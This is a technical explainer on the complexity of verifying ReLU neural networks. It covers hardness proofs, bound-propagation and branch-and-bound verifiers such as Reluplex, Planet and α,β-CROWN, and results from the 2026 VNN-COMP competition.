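| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| (1/2, 1/2) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

At (1/2, 1/2) every literal has the value 1/2, so the two literals in each clause add up to 1 and the clause contributes 1. This is the only point in the square where y1 reaches 4, since all four ReLUs are zero only if x1 + x2 = 1 and x1 = x2. Without the condition on y2, this point would make the query sat even though the formula has no solution. But y2 is 1 there, which violates the condition, so the query is unsat.

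The annual competition's SAT ReLU benchmark uses the same idea. Its author, Edoardo Manino, wanted queries with known answers, so that a false unsat would be obvious. He generated 50 random formulas with a solution and 50 without, with 2 to 100 variables and one to five clauses per variable. According to Ladner and colleagues, a formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with v inputs, one hidden layer of c + 2v ReLUs, and two outputs. These sizes match the construction above and give at most 700 ReLUs. The benchmark's query requires y1 ≥ 1 and y2 ≤ 0, whereas the one above requires y1 ≥ m. Subtracting m − 1 from the first output of the network above makes the conditions identical.

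### The gaps in the first proofs

Katz and colleagues published a proof of NP-completeness in 2017, in the same paper as the ACAS Xu properties. Ruan and colleagues later gave another. Sälzer and Lange found flaws in both proofs but saw no reason to doubt the result.

Katz and colleagues used the input as the witness and gave no argument that a short one exists. Their proof of hardness also had a faulty test for inputs that are neither 0 nor 1. For a small number ε, they calculated

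ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1)

and required the result to lie between 0 and ε. They believed that only values of x within ε of 0 or 1 would pass. At x = 1/2, however, both ReLUs are inactive and the result is 0, which passes. In fact, for any ε up to 1/2, every x between 0 and 1 passes, so the test excludes nothing. In the four-clause example, the point (1/2, 1/2) would count as a violating input, and the translation would report a solution that doesn't exist.

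Ruan and colleagues used the sign of a number to represent true or false. This fails because the signs of two numbers do not always determine the sign of their sum. For example, 2 − 3 is negative and 2 − 1 is positive, even though −3 and −1 have the same sign.

Sälzer and Lange replaced the faulty test with this one:

ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2

It equals |x − 1/2| − 1/2, so it is zero only at 0 and 1. This holds for every real x, so the precondition doesn't have to limit the inputs. The term ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) does need such a limit, because it is also zero for every negative x. Katz and colleagues repaired their hardness proof differently in an extended version of their paper, but that version still had no bound on the length of the input.

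### How simple can a hard network be?

Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem is NP-hard even for several very restricted kinds of network, including those with one hidden layer and a single output. For a formula with n variables, their network adds up the distance of each input from 1/2 and subtracts ReLU(1 − s) for each clause. The query is whether the output can equal n/2. The distances add up to n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1, and the subtracted terms are all zero only if every clause is true. For the four-clause formula, the output would have to reach 1, but it never exceeds 0.

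The problem also remains NP-hard if every weight and bias is either zero, a fixed negative number or a fixed positive number, regardless of which two non-zero numbers are chosen. It is still NP-hard if every unit has at most two inputs with non-zero weights. Sälzer and Lange point out that networks in practical use easily meet these conditions.

All of these networks need at least one input per variable. If the number of inputs is fixed instead, the problem becomes polynomial for networks with a single hidden layer. With two inputs, each ReLU switches between active and inactive along a straight line. Twenty ReLUs therefore divide the plane into at most 211 regions, and every input in a region has the same activation pattern. An algorithm can list these patterns, at most 211 of the 1,048,576 conceivable ones, and solve a linear program for each. In general, as *Complexity of Injectivity and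 Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) notes, the number of regions for m ReLUs and d inputs grows no faster than m^d.

Each further layer can divide every existing region again. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives a bound of about n^(hd) regions for a network with d inputs and h hidden layers of n ReLUs each. This is polynomial in n if d and h are fixed, but it can still be enormous. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and six layers of 50 ReLUs. Fifty ReLUs can divide a five-dimensional space into at most 2,369,936 regions, so six layers give an upper limit of about 2 × 10^38.

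Fixing only the number of inputs isn't enough, because extra layers can fold the input space repeatedly. The function 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Applying it ten times in a row takes 20 ReLUs and gives a zigzag with 1,024 straight pieces, while a single layer of 20 ReLUs with one input gives at most 21. Froese and colleagues proved that, if the number of layers is unlimited, it is NP-hard to decide whether a network with one input ever has a positive output.

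Froese and colleagues also examined whether the number of inputs, d, could be kept out of the exponent. In a running time such as n^d, each additional input multiplies the time by n. A running time in which d affects only a separate factor and the power of n stays fixed would be much better. They found strong evidence against such an algorithm, even for networks with one hidden layer, by translating a known hard problem into verification. The problem is to find k nodes in a coloured graph, one of each colour, that are all connected to each other. The number of network inputs grows only in proportion to k, so a verification algorithm of this kind would also give one for the graph problem, which most complexity theorists think is impossible.

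The same paper has a stronger result, that listing the regions is essentially the fastest possible method. This result depends on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that solving 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. 陳 reports that OpenAI presented a refutation of this hypothesis in October 2026, which removes the basis for the result. The evidence from the graph problem rests on a weaker assumption, which the refutation does not affect. The refutation also doesn't settle P versus NP, since an algorithm can be faster than exponential without running in polynomial time.

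Bournez, Cohen and Wurm proved in *Iterated Narrow Networks* (November 2026) that verification is also NP-complete for narrow networks, with four inputs and at most four units in any layer, if the number of layers is unlimited. The problem is polynomial for networks with one unit per layer and NP-complete for three, while the answer for two is unknown. They conclude that the difficulty of verification grows with depth and not with width. This holds for their networks, which have a small, fixed number of inputs. Sälzer and Lange's networks have a single hidden layer and are hard to verify because they have many inputs and many ReLUs.

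### Other activations and networks in a loop

If a network has no non-linear step, the whole query is one linear program, so verification is in P. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) contrasts this with queries in which the weights can change instead of the inputs. These are hard even without a non-linear step, because unknown weights in successive layers multiply each other. They are at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution.

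Sälzer and Lange showed that the problem stays in NP when ReLU is replaced by another piecewise linear function, with a witness that records which piece each unit uses. Smooth functions such as the sigmoid and tanh involve the exponential function, so fixing a pattern no longer produces a linear program. According to Bournez and colleagues, whether any algorithm can always answer queries about networks with these functions exactly depends on contested hypotheses.

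The usual workaround is to allow a tolerance δ. The answer must be "yes" if some output comes within δ of the unwanted region, and "no" if every output stays more than 2δ away from it. Either answer is acceptable in between. Bournez and colleagues proved that verification with this tolerance is NP-complete for the sigmoid, tanh and most other common activations, even with six units per layer.

*DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) lists several results showing that some other networks are even harder to verify. Quantized networks, which calculate with short integers, are PSPACE-hard to verify if the requirement is about strings of bits. PSPACE is the class of problems an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and it includes all of NP and coNP. For some graph neural networks, whose inputs are collections of linked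 items, verification is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can give the right answer in every case.

Undecidability also arises for ordinary ReLU networks that run in a loop. When a network steers an aircraft, for example, its output changes the aircraft's position, which affects the network's next input. Bournez and colleagues studied the simplest version, in which a network of width four repeatedly receives its own output as input. The question is whether some starting point in one region ever leads to another region, and the complexity depends on the number of steps allowed:

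| Limit on the number of steps | Complexity |
|---|---|
| About as large as the query itself | NP-complete |
| Any number, written in binary | NEXP-complete |
| No limit | Undecidable |

In the first case, we can stack one copy of the network per step and get an ordinary deep network. In the second, a step limit written in about 30 binary digits allows a billion steps, so stacking would make the network exponentially larger than the query. NEXP is defined like NP but allows exponential instead of polynomial time to check a witness.

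The proof shows that such a loop can imitate any Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The network stores a tape of 0s and 1s as one number in base 4, with the digit 1 for each 0 and the digit 3 for each 1. The tape 1, 0, 1 becomes 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 0.859375. Multiplying by 4 and subtracting 3 removes the first symbol and leaves 0.4375, which stands for 0, 1. Numbers that start with the digit 1 lie between 0.25 and 0.5, and those that start with 3 lie between 0.75 and 1. The gap between these ranges gives the output of a ReLU network, which cannot jump, room to change from one value to another.

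But the domain is a whole box, and most of the numbers in it don't represent a tape because they contain a 0 or a 2 in base 4. One of the network's four values therefore serves as a flag that becomes positive as soon as the machine reads an invalid digit and never returns to zero. The query counts only runs in which the flag is still zero, just as the condition y2 ≤ 0 excludes meaningless inputs in the 3-SAT encoding. With no limit on the number of steps, an algorithm for these queries could decide whether any given program eventually stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

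### The length of unsat certificates

A sat query always has a short witness, but nothing so far provides an equally short proof that a property holds. Deciding whether a property holds is the same problem as deciding whether a violating input exists, with yes and no swapped. Bollig shows that it is coNP-complete, and Bournez and colleagues show the same for networks of width four.

Suppose every unsat query had a certificate of polynomial length that a proof checker could confirm in polynomial time. The certificate would be a short witness that the property holds, so deciding whether the property holds would be in NP. Since this problem is coNP-complete, every problem in coNP reduces to it and would also be in NP. Swapping yes and no answers would then show that every problem in NP is in coNP, so NP and coNP would be equal.

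Most complexity theorists believe that NP and coNP are different. If they are right, then for every possible certificate format, some unsat queries have no certificate of polynomial length.

A simple format shows how certificates can become long. For the running example with the requirement y < 2.5, a certificate could go through the four activation patterns:

- If both ReLUs are active, y = 2·x1, which is at most 2.
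- If only the first is active, y = x1 + x2, which is at most 2.
- If only the second is active, y = x1 − x2, which is at most 2.
- If both are inactive, y = 0.

None of the patterns allows y ≥ 2.5, so the query is unsat. For an ACAS Xu network, the same format would need up to 2^300 entries, about 2 × 10^90. A better format can rule out many patterns with one argument, but if NP and coNP differ, no format can keep the proof short for every unsat query.

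No one has proved that NP and coNP differ. If P were equal to NP, then NP and coNP would also be equal, because a polynomial-time algorithm that answers a question can also answer its opposite. A proof that some certificates must be long would therefore also prove that P and NP are different.

A long certificate can still be easy to check if each step is simple, and the main demands are then storage and time. A certificate of polynomial length can be too large to use, since n^10 is a polynomial.

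### What hardness means for a particular network

NP-hardness means that, unless P equals NP, no algorithm can answer every query about ReLU networks in polynomial time, but a given query may still be easy. The proofs construct networks that encode logical formulas, and a network trained to recognise digits or avoid collisions may have no comparable structure. In 2017, Katz and colleagues proved property 3 for 42 ACAS Xu networks, although each had 2^300 conceivable activation patterns.

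Such successes may occur because the hard cases depend on exact coincidences between weights, which training would be unlikely to produce. If so, adding a little random noise to the weights should make hard networks easy to verify. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that noise doesn't always have this effect.

The proof uses a different encoding of 3-SAT, with four ReLUs per clause and a single output. In this encoding, rounding every input to 0 or 1 never lowers the output, so a fractional point such as (1/2, 1/2) cannot give a higher output than the best true/false assignment. The largest possible output is one third of the maximum number of clauses that can be true at the same time. It is already NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment makes at least a tenth of the clauses false. For a formula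 with m clauses, the largest output is m/3 in the first case and at most 0.3m in the second.

Soltanalian then adds random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 to every weight and bias. The noise changes the output, but almost never by enough to close the gap between m/3 and 0.3m, which grows with the number of clauses. For 64 or more clauses, the probability that the correct answer changes is below 0.04%. So no sound and complete verifier can have a polynomial average running time on the noisy version of every network, unless randomised algorithms can solve all NP problems in polynomial time. Soltanalian notes that this does not show typical trained networks to be hard, because the noise is added to a worst-case network.

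The total number of ReLUs is also a poor guide to difficulty, because many may be unable to switch within the domain. Bournez and colleagues say the number that can switch governs difficulty for complete verifiers in practice. In the robustness example with ε = 0.1, x1 + x2 is at least 0.7 and x1 − x2 is at least 0.1, so both ReLUs are active throughout the box. Only one of the four patterns can occur, so one linear program for each rival label is enough to settle the query.

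## How does a verifier show that no violating input exists?

A verifier could settle any query about a ReLU network by checking every activation pattern, but an ACAS Xu network has 2^300 conceivable patterns. Verifiers avoid checking most of them individually by calculating an upper bound on the output that covers many patterns at once. If the bound is low enough, the requirement holds for all of those patterns. Otherwise, the verifier splits the query into cases and calculates a new bound for each.

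Pulina and Tacchella published an early method of this kind in 2010. It used an approximation of the network and refined that approximation whenever it produced a false counterexample. Ehlers (2017) notes in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* that their networks had only six nodes, and that another group still found 26 nodes challenging in 2015.

The running example shows how the modern methods work. The two ReLUs take inputs z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2 and produce outputs h1 and h2, so the network's output is y = h1 + h2. The requirement is that y < 2.5 on the whole square. The largest output is 2, but the verifier is not given this value.

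### Interval arithmetic

The cheapest method finds a lower and an upper limit for every value in the network, one layer at a time. The upper limit of a weighted sum comes from the upper limits of the terms with positive weights and the lower limits of those with negative weights. A ReLU turns any negative limit into zero. For the running example, this gives:

- x1 and x2 are between −1 and 1
- z1 and z2 are between −2 and 2
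- h1 and h2 are between 0 and 2
- y is between 0 and 4

Since the upper bound of 4 is not below 2.5, it leaves open whether a violating input exists. The output could reach 4 only if z1 and z2 were both 2, which would require x1 = 2, outside the square. Interval arithmetic doesn't account for this because it bounds each sum separately.

The error from using intervals grows quickly with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin compared a more careful method with a version that used intervals for some of the inner layers. The final bounds differed by up to 5.6 in networks with four layers of 256 units, and by up to 792 in a network with six.

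The verifier can still use intervals to find the ReLUs that cannot switch within the domain, and it can treat those as linear. The other ReLUs, called unstable, need an approximation.

### The triangle relaxation

Suppose the input z of a ReLU has a lower limit l below zero and an upper limit u above zero. Ehlers replaced the exact constraint h = ReLU(z) with three linear ones:

- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)

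On a graph of h against z, these constraints enclose a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The ReLU's graph runs along the two lower sides, so the triangle contains every possible pair of z and h, along with many pairs that never occur. It is the smallest convex region that contains the graph, so no linear constraints on a single ReLU can be tighter.

In the running example l = −2 and u = 2, and the third constraint becomes h ≤ z/2 + 1. Adding it up for both ReLUs gives:

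y ≤ (z1/2 + 1) + (z2/2 + 1) = x1 + 2 ≤ 3

The x2 terms cancel, which the interval method missed because it bounded the two sums separately. This lowers the limit from 4 to 3, which is still too high. At the point (1, 0), for example, both sums are 1, but the triangle allows each ReLU to output 1.5 instead of 1.

A verifier that stops here must return "unknown". The bound of 3 is sound because a relaxation only adds behaviours, but the verifier would compute the same bound for y < 1.5, a requirement that is false.

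### Working backwards from the output

A linear programming solver can find the exact maximum that the triangles allow, but this is slow for large networks. The calculation above avoided using a solver by replacing each ReLU with a line, writing the result in terms of x1 and x2, and taking the largest value on the square, which for a linear function is always at a corner.

CROWN, a method from 2018, does the same for deeper networks. It starts with the output and substitutes backwards, one layer at a time, until only the network's inputs remain. To draw the lines, it needs the limits l and u for every unstable ReLU, so it first runs the same procedure for each of those ReLUs, beginning with the first layer.

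An upper limit on the output doesn't always need the upper line. If a ReLU's output enters with a negative weight, the verifier needs a line below the ReLU instead. Any line h ≥ α·z with α between 0 and 1 will do. Suppose we want an upper limit on h1 − h2, the sort of difference between two scores that appears in a robustness query:

h1 − h2 ≤ z1/2 + 1 − α·z2 = (0.5 − α)·x1 + (0.5 + α)·x2 + 1

The largest value on the square is 3 with α = 1 and 2 with α = 0. The limit of 2 is exact, because h1 − h2 equals 2 at (1, 1). Every choice of α gives a valid limit, so the verifier can search for the best one. An improved version, α-CROWN, gives each unstable ReLU its own α and adjusts them all in small steps that tighten the limit. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, show that for a single layer whose inputs are known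 only as intervals, the best α gives the exact limit. The remaining error comes from using intervals to describe the inputs.

### Branch and bound

To get from 3 to below 2.5, the verifier can split on the first ReLU. In one case it is inactive, so h1 = 0 and y = h2, which is at most 2. In the other case it is active, so h1 = x1 + x2 exactly, but the second ReLU still needs its triangle:

y ≤ (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1

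This is 3 at (1, 1), so the limit hasn't improved, and the verifier splits this case again. The complete search is a tree with three leaves:

- Whole square: y ≤ 3, split on the first ReLU
  - First ReLU inactive: y = h2 ≤ 2, done
  - First ReLU active: y ≤ 3, split on the second ReLU
    - Second ReLU inactive: y = x1 + x2 ≤ 2, done
    - Second ReLU active: y = 2·x1 ≤ 2, done

The limits for all three leaves are below 2.5, and together the leaves cover the square, so the query is unsat. The verifier can also record the multipliers that prove each leaf's limit, which a certificate needs.

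The first leaf covers two activation patterns with one calculation, and a leaf in a large network can cover an enormous number. To prove property 3 for 42 ACAS Xu networks, *Reluplex* needed 52,080 splits, or about 1,240 per network.

This method is called branch and bound. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a loop over a list of open cases that starts with only the original query. The verifier takes a case off the list and computes its bound. If the bound doesn't rule out a violation, the verifier chooses an unstable ReLU and adds two cases to the list, one with the ReLU active and one with it inactive. If the list becomes empty, the result is unsat, meaning that no violating input exists. When a case has no ReLUs left to split, a linear program gives the exact answer, which makes the method complete.

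The verifier can also split the domain instead of a ReLU. For the running example, it can cut the range of x1 into three pieces and draw new triangles for each:

| Range of x1 | Range of z1 and of z2 | Upper limit on y |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | −2 to 1 | 1.33 |
| 0 to 0.5 | −1 to 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 to 1 | −0.5 to 2 | 2.4 |

Splitting the input ranges into smaller boxes works well for networks with few inputs, such as the ACAS Xu networks, which have five. It is much less practical for images, since halving the range of each pixel in a 784-pixel image would produce 2^784 boxes.

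### Reluplex, Planet and mixed-integer programming

Two verifiers from 2017, Reluplex and Ehlers's Planet, grew out of solvers for logical formulas. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) and its longer successor, *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019), later described both as forms of branch and bound.

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. The simplex method starts with a value for every variable and repeatedly repairs the ones that are out of range, while keeping the equations true. Reluplex also lets a ReLU's output temporarily differ from the correct value for its input, and adds rules for repairing that. Katz and colleagues demonstrate the method in *Reluplex* by checking whether a network that computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between 0 and 1, can produce an output between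 0.5 and 1.

1. All values start at 0, so the output is too low. Reluplex raises it to 0.5 and raises the first ReLU's output to match.
2. The first ReLU now outputs 0.5 from an input of 0. Reluplex raises its input to 0.5.
3. This makes x equal to 0.5 and the second ReLU's input −0.5. Its output is already 0, so everything is consistent.

The answer is sat, and Reluplex found it without splitting. In the running example, no series of repairs can succeed because no violating input exists. Reluplex counts how often it has repaired each ReLU and splits on a ReLU at its fifth repair.

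Tightening the limits during the search avoids many splits. Katz and colleagues often saw that after splits on about 10% of the ReLUs, the new limits fixed all the others. They also used conflict analysis, which finds the split responsible for a contradiction. If a contradiction appears after eight nested splits but the fifth caused it, Reluplex can undo the last three at once.

Planet uses the triangle relaxation, which is tighter than the one in Reluplex. A solver for logical formulas chooses which ReLUs are active, and a linear programming solver checks whether the choices so far can all hold together. If they can't, Planet finds a small set of them that conflict and never tries that combination again.

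A third approach is to hand the whole query to a mixed-integer programming solver, which handles linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each unstable ReLU gets a variable d that is 1 if the ReLU is active and 0 if it is inactive:

- h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z
- h ≤ u·d
- h ≤ z − l·(1 − d)

If d = 1, the last constraint becomes h ≤ z, so h equals z. If d = 0, the second line forces h to be 0. Solvers usually begin by letting d take any value between 0 and 1, in which case the constraints allow exactly the triangle. The solver then splits on d, which is the same as splitting on the ReLU. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) reports that exact methods could previously need hours for one input to a network with about 100 ReLUs. In 2017, Tjeng and Tedrake made the approach practical for a moderately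 large digit classifier, mainly through careful preprocessing.

These solvers' performance depends heavily on the limits they receive. Katz and colleagues gave Gurobi, a commercial solver, eight simple queries about ACAS Xu networks. Gurobi answered three within four hours each, while Reluplex answered all eight. Gurobi was fast when it didn't need to split and timed out whenever it did. Ehlers found Gurobi too slow on 500 queries about a vehicle collision network, but once he added Planet's triangle constraints, Gurobi was faster than Planet on most of them.

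### Why the tree can grow exponentially

Each split turns one case into two, so a query with n unstable ReLUs can end in 2^n leaves. Tight bounds let the verifier stop most branches early, but the number of remaining branches can still grow exponentially.

The summed output of 20 copies of the running example, each with its own two inputs, has a true maximum of 40, but the triangles give a limit of 60. Settling one copy takes three leaves and lowers the limit by 1, so proving that the sum stays below 50 requires settling 11 copies on every branch of the tree. If the verifier settles them one after another, it ends with 3^11 = 177,147 leaves. With 40 copies and a sum that must stay below 100, it has to settle 21 copies on every branch and ends with about 10 billion leaves.

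A larger domain has a similar effect because it makes more ReLUs unstable and the triangles bigger. Ehlers tested a small digit classifier on an image of a 3, keeping the pixels near the border fixed. Planet took under two minutes to prove that changing the other pixels by up to 8% could not turn the 3 into a 4. When he allowed changes of up to 12%, Planet had not produced an answer after four hours.

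### Choosing splits and learning from them

The order of the splits matters. In the example with 20 copies, a verifier might split on the first ReLU of every copy before splitting on any of the second ones. On the branch where all the first ReLUs are active, the limit would still be 60 after 20 splits.

A simple rule is to split on the ReLU with the largest triangle, whose area is u·|l|/2. The area is 2 for both ReLUs in the running example, but only 0.1 for a ReLU with l = −0.1 and u = 2. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) calls this area the relaxation error and argues that the choice of split determines how well a verifier scales. However, a large triangle hardly matters if the ReLU has little influence on the output. Some verifiers therefore try several splits and compare the resulting limits before choosing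 one, which takes longer per split.

Ren and colleagues' tool saves time by splitting on several ReLUs at once, then searching for the point on the branch where the limit first became good enough. This works because the limit nearly always improves as a branch gets deeper. On 500 image classification queries, the method cut the average time by 17% to 30%.

Verifiers can also reuse what they learn in one part of the tree. Suppose a verifier has ruled out the case in which ReLUs 1 and 2 are active and ReLU 3 is inactive. If r is 1 for an active ReLU and 0 for an inactive one, it can add this constraint to the whole query:

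r1 + r2 − r3 ≤ 1

The only combination that violates this constraint is the one already ruled out. Such a constraint is called a cutting plane, or cut. Because the relaxation also allows r to take values between 0 and 1, a cut can improve the limits even where the verifier hasn't split on these ReLUs. Shorter cuts are better because they exclude more cases.

In *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, Davis and Wu (2026) look for such facts before the search begins. Their method fixes each unstable ReLU as active, then as inactive, and quickly recalculates the bounds each time. If one choice is impossible, the other must hold. If a choice forces another ReLU into one state, the method also records that. It uses these facts, called lemmas, to discard cases and shorten cuts.

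On the running example, this removes the need for a tree. If either ReLU is inactive, y is at most 2, so a violating input would have to make both active. But if both are active, y = 2·x1, which is also at most 2, so no violating input exists. In the example with 20 copies, the method can't fix the state of any ReLU at the start, because making one inactive only lowers the upper bound from 60 to 59.

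Davis and Wu added the method to Marabou, which runs on ordinary processors, and α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition. Both verifiers already used cuts.

| Verifier | Benchmark | Unsat answers without lemmas | Unsat answers with lemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou | ACAS Xu | 99 | 124 |
| Marabou | MNIST | 102 | 137 |
| Marabou | SafeNLP | 242 | 266 |
| α,β-CROWN | CIFAR CNN-A-Adv | 91 | 92 |
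| α,β-CROWN | CIFAR CNN-A-Mix | 88 | 90 |
| α,β-CROWN | CIFAR CNN-B-Adv | 95 | 97 |
| α,β-CROWN | TinyImageNet | 131 | 135 |

The largest gain is 34%, for Marabou on MNIST. The gains for α,β-CROWN are small. On CNN-B-Adv, its average number of cases fell from about 9,100 to 2,700, but its average time fell only from 17.9 to 16.1 seconds. Marabou found 21 fewer violating inputs on SafeNLP, which Davis and Wu attribute to the search visiting cases in a different order.

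### Using graphics processors

Older verifiers solved a linear program for each case. β-CROWN, from 2021, avoids this by adding a multiple of each split's condition to its linear bound. For example, the split "the first ReLU is inactive" gives the condition x1 + x2 ≤ 0. β-CROWN adjusts the multiple, β, together with the α values.

The whole calculation then consists of matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do quickly. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, the software behind α,β-CROWN can process up to hundreds of thousands of cases in one batch. They found that most of the memory used during the search holds the α values for these cases, not the network's weights.

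α,β-CROWN combines most of the methods described so far. Its developers write in the report by Ladner and colleagues that it uses bound propagation, branch and bound and cutting planes, and switches to mixed-integer programming for some smaller networks.

### Tighter relaxations

Tighter limits at the start can make splitting unnecessary. A verifier can get them from the requirement itself, as Planet does. If the running example had a violating input, y would be at least 2.5 there, and because y ≤ x1 + 2, x1 would be at least 0.5. The table of x1 ranges above shows that y is then at most 2.4, so no violating input exists. With 20 copies this doesn't help at first, because no single copy has to have a large output.

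The triangle is the best linear relaxation for one ReLU, so a tighter relaxation has to consider several ReLUs together. Raghunathan and colleagues did this in 2018 with a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem that includes variables for the products of pairs of values. They described each ReLU exactly by h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h·(h − z) = 0, where the last condition means h is either 0 or z. They then relaxed these conditions by replacing numbers with vectors and products with dot products.

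They used the two ReLUs of the running example to show the advantage over triangles. In the vector version, x1 and x2 are vectors with a length of at most 1, and the value of a variable is its component along a fixed direction. The condition h·(h − z) = 0 puts h on a sphere that has z as its diameter. The largest possible value of h is therefore half the sum of z's value and z's length. For both ReLUs together:

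y ≤ (2·(value of x1) + length of (x1 + x2) + length of (x1 − x2)) / 2

Each of the two lengths can be as large as 2, but their squares add up to at most 4, so the lengths add up to at most 2√2. This gives y ≤ 1 + √2, or about 2.41, which proves the requirement without a split. Limiting each length to 2 separately would give only y ≤ 3, the same as with triangles. Limiting the lengths together also works for 20 copies, where the limit is about 48.3.

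The difference was large on real networks too. Raghunathan and colleagues tested a four-layer digit classifier trained to resist attacks, with ε = 0.1. Triangles with interval limits proved robustness for none of the 1,000 test images. The semidefinite program proved it for 82%, but it took about 25 minutes per image instead of five.

Two papers from 2026 try to make such relaxations tighter or faster. Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026), in *(DNN)²*, add the condition that products of non-negative values cannot be negative. On 100 random networks with two inputs and ten ReLUs, the result matched the exact answer in 95% of queries. Their faster solver can stop at a solution that is only locally best, whose value is not a valid limit. It therefore needs an extra check that no better solution exists, which so far takes about as much computation as solving the original problem.

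Chiu and colleagues improve bound propagation for Euclidean distance, where the domain is a ball instead of a box. Drawing a box around the ball adds a lot of space, since with 784 pixels the box's corners are 28 times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. An earlier method from 2025 used ellipsoids lined up with the axes, but multiplying by a layer's weights usually tilts them. The new method tracks the tilted shape. On five image classifiers it raised certified accuracy by 17 to 57.5 percentage points over the earlier method, and by 27 to 63.5 points when combined with branch and bound. The gains were much smaller, 2 to 11.5 points, for networks trained to change their outputs only gradually.

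### Looking for a violating input first

All these methods are slow at finding a violating input. No valid limit can rule out a case that contains one, so the verifier may keep splitting that case until it has no unstable ReLUs left. One violating input is enough for a sat answer, so many verifiers start with an attack, which is a quick, direct search for one.

The usual attack is projected gradient descent. It starts at some input, computes which small change would move the output most towards a violation, takes a step in that direction, and returns to the domain if the step went outside. Suppose the requirement for the running example is y < 1.5 and the attack starts at (0.2, 0.1). Both ReLUs are active there, so y = 2·x1 and the attack increases x1. At (1, 0.1) the output is 2, so the query is sat.

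The attack can also fail when a violating input exists. At (−0.5, 0), both ReLUs are inactive and small changes leave the output at 0, so the attack has no direction to follow. The same happens across a quarter of the square, which is one reason to start the attack from several points. If the attack fails, the verifier must continue to branch and bound.

In Davis and Wu's experiments, α,β-CROWN gave 307 sat answers on its four benchmarks, and the attack found all of them before any splitting. These answers took at most 2.4 seconds on average, compared with up to 31 seconds for unsat answers. Attack and proof both fail on some queries. For one image classifier that Chiu and colleagues tested, 36.5% of the test images were misclassified or successfully attacked, and their new method with branch and bound proved robustness for 49%. The remaining 14.5% were unknown after 150 seconds each.

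## How large are the networks and domains that can be verified today?

Results from different verifiers are comparable only under common conditions, which the annual competition, VNN-COMP, has provided since 2020.

### The 2026 competition

All entrants read the same ONNX and VNN-LIB files, and the organisers run every tool on rented Amazon machines of equal cost. A team can choose a machine with 64 processor cores or one with fewer cores and a graphics processor. Ten of the 13 tools in 2026 used a graphics processor with 24 GB of memory. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets a time limit for each query. These limits should total at most six hours per benchmark, but two benchmarks exceeded that. The average limit in the main track was about 141 seconds.

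The organisers add up each tool's points on a benchmark and scale them so that the best tool gets 100. A benchmark with 12 queries therefore counts as much as one with 1,080, and speed earns no extra points. The main track had 24 benchmarks, for a maximum score of 2,400. Ladner and colleagues report these results, among others:

| Tool | Score | Settled, of 3,373 | Unsat | Sat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
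| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 1,028 | 963 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 |

α,β-CROWN has won every year since 2021. Vorobyov and Ilyushin list its first four wins, and Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report the fifth. The field has also grown, from 16 main benchmarks in 2025 to 24 in 2026.

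α,β-CROWN settled 94% of the queries, but that is not a success rate for neural networks in general. Nearly a third of the queries come from SafeNLP, whose networks have only 128 ReLUs. Without them, the figure is 91%. The entrants also choose the main track by vote, and a benchmark needs support from at least half of them. On the other hand, the designers of several image benchmarks left out images that a simple bound calculation could verify, which makes those benchmarks harder than a random sample.

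Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, wrote SuperSimple as a baseline that uses only basic methods. It runs an attack, calculates bounds and stops if neither settles the query, without splitting the query into smaller problems. It settled 46% of the queries, finding 85% as many violating inputs as the winner but only 27% as many proofs.

Vibecheck came second in its first year, with no answers marked wrong. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It combines mostly known methods, including α-CROWN's adjustable lines, mixed-integer programming, and branch and bound on a graphics processor. Its result suggests that a team no longer needs several years to program a competitive verifier, at least once researchers have published the methods.

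### ACAS Xu, 2017 to 2026

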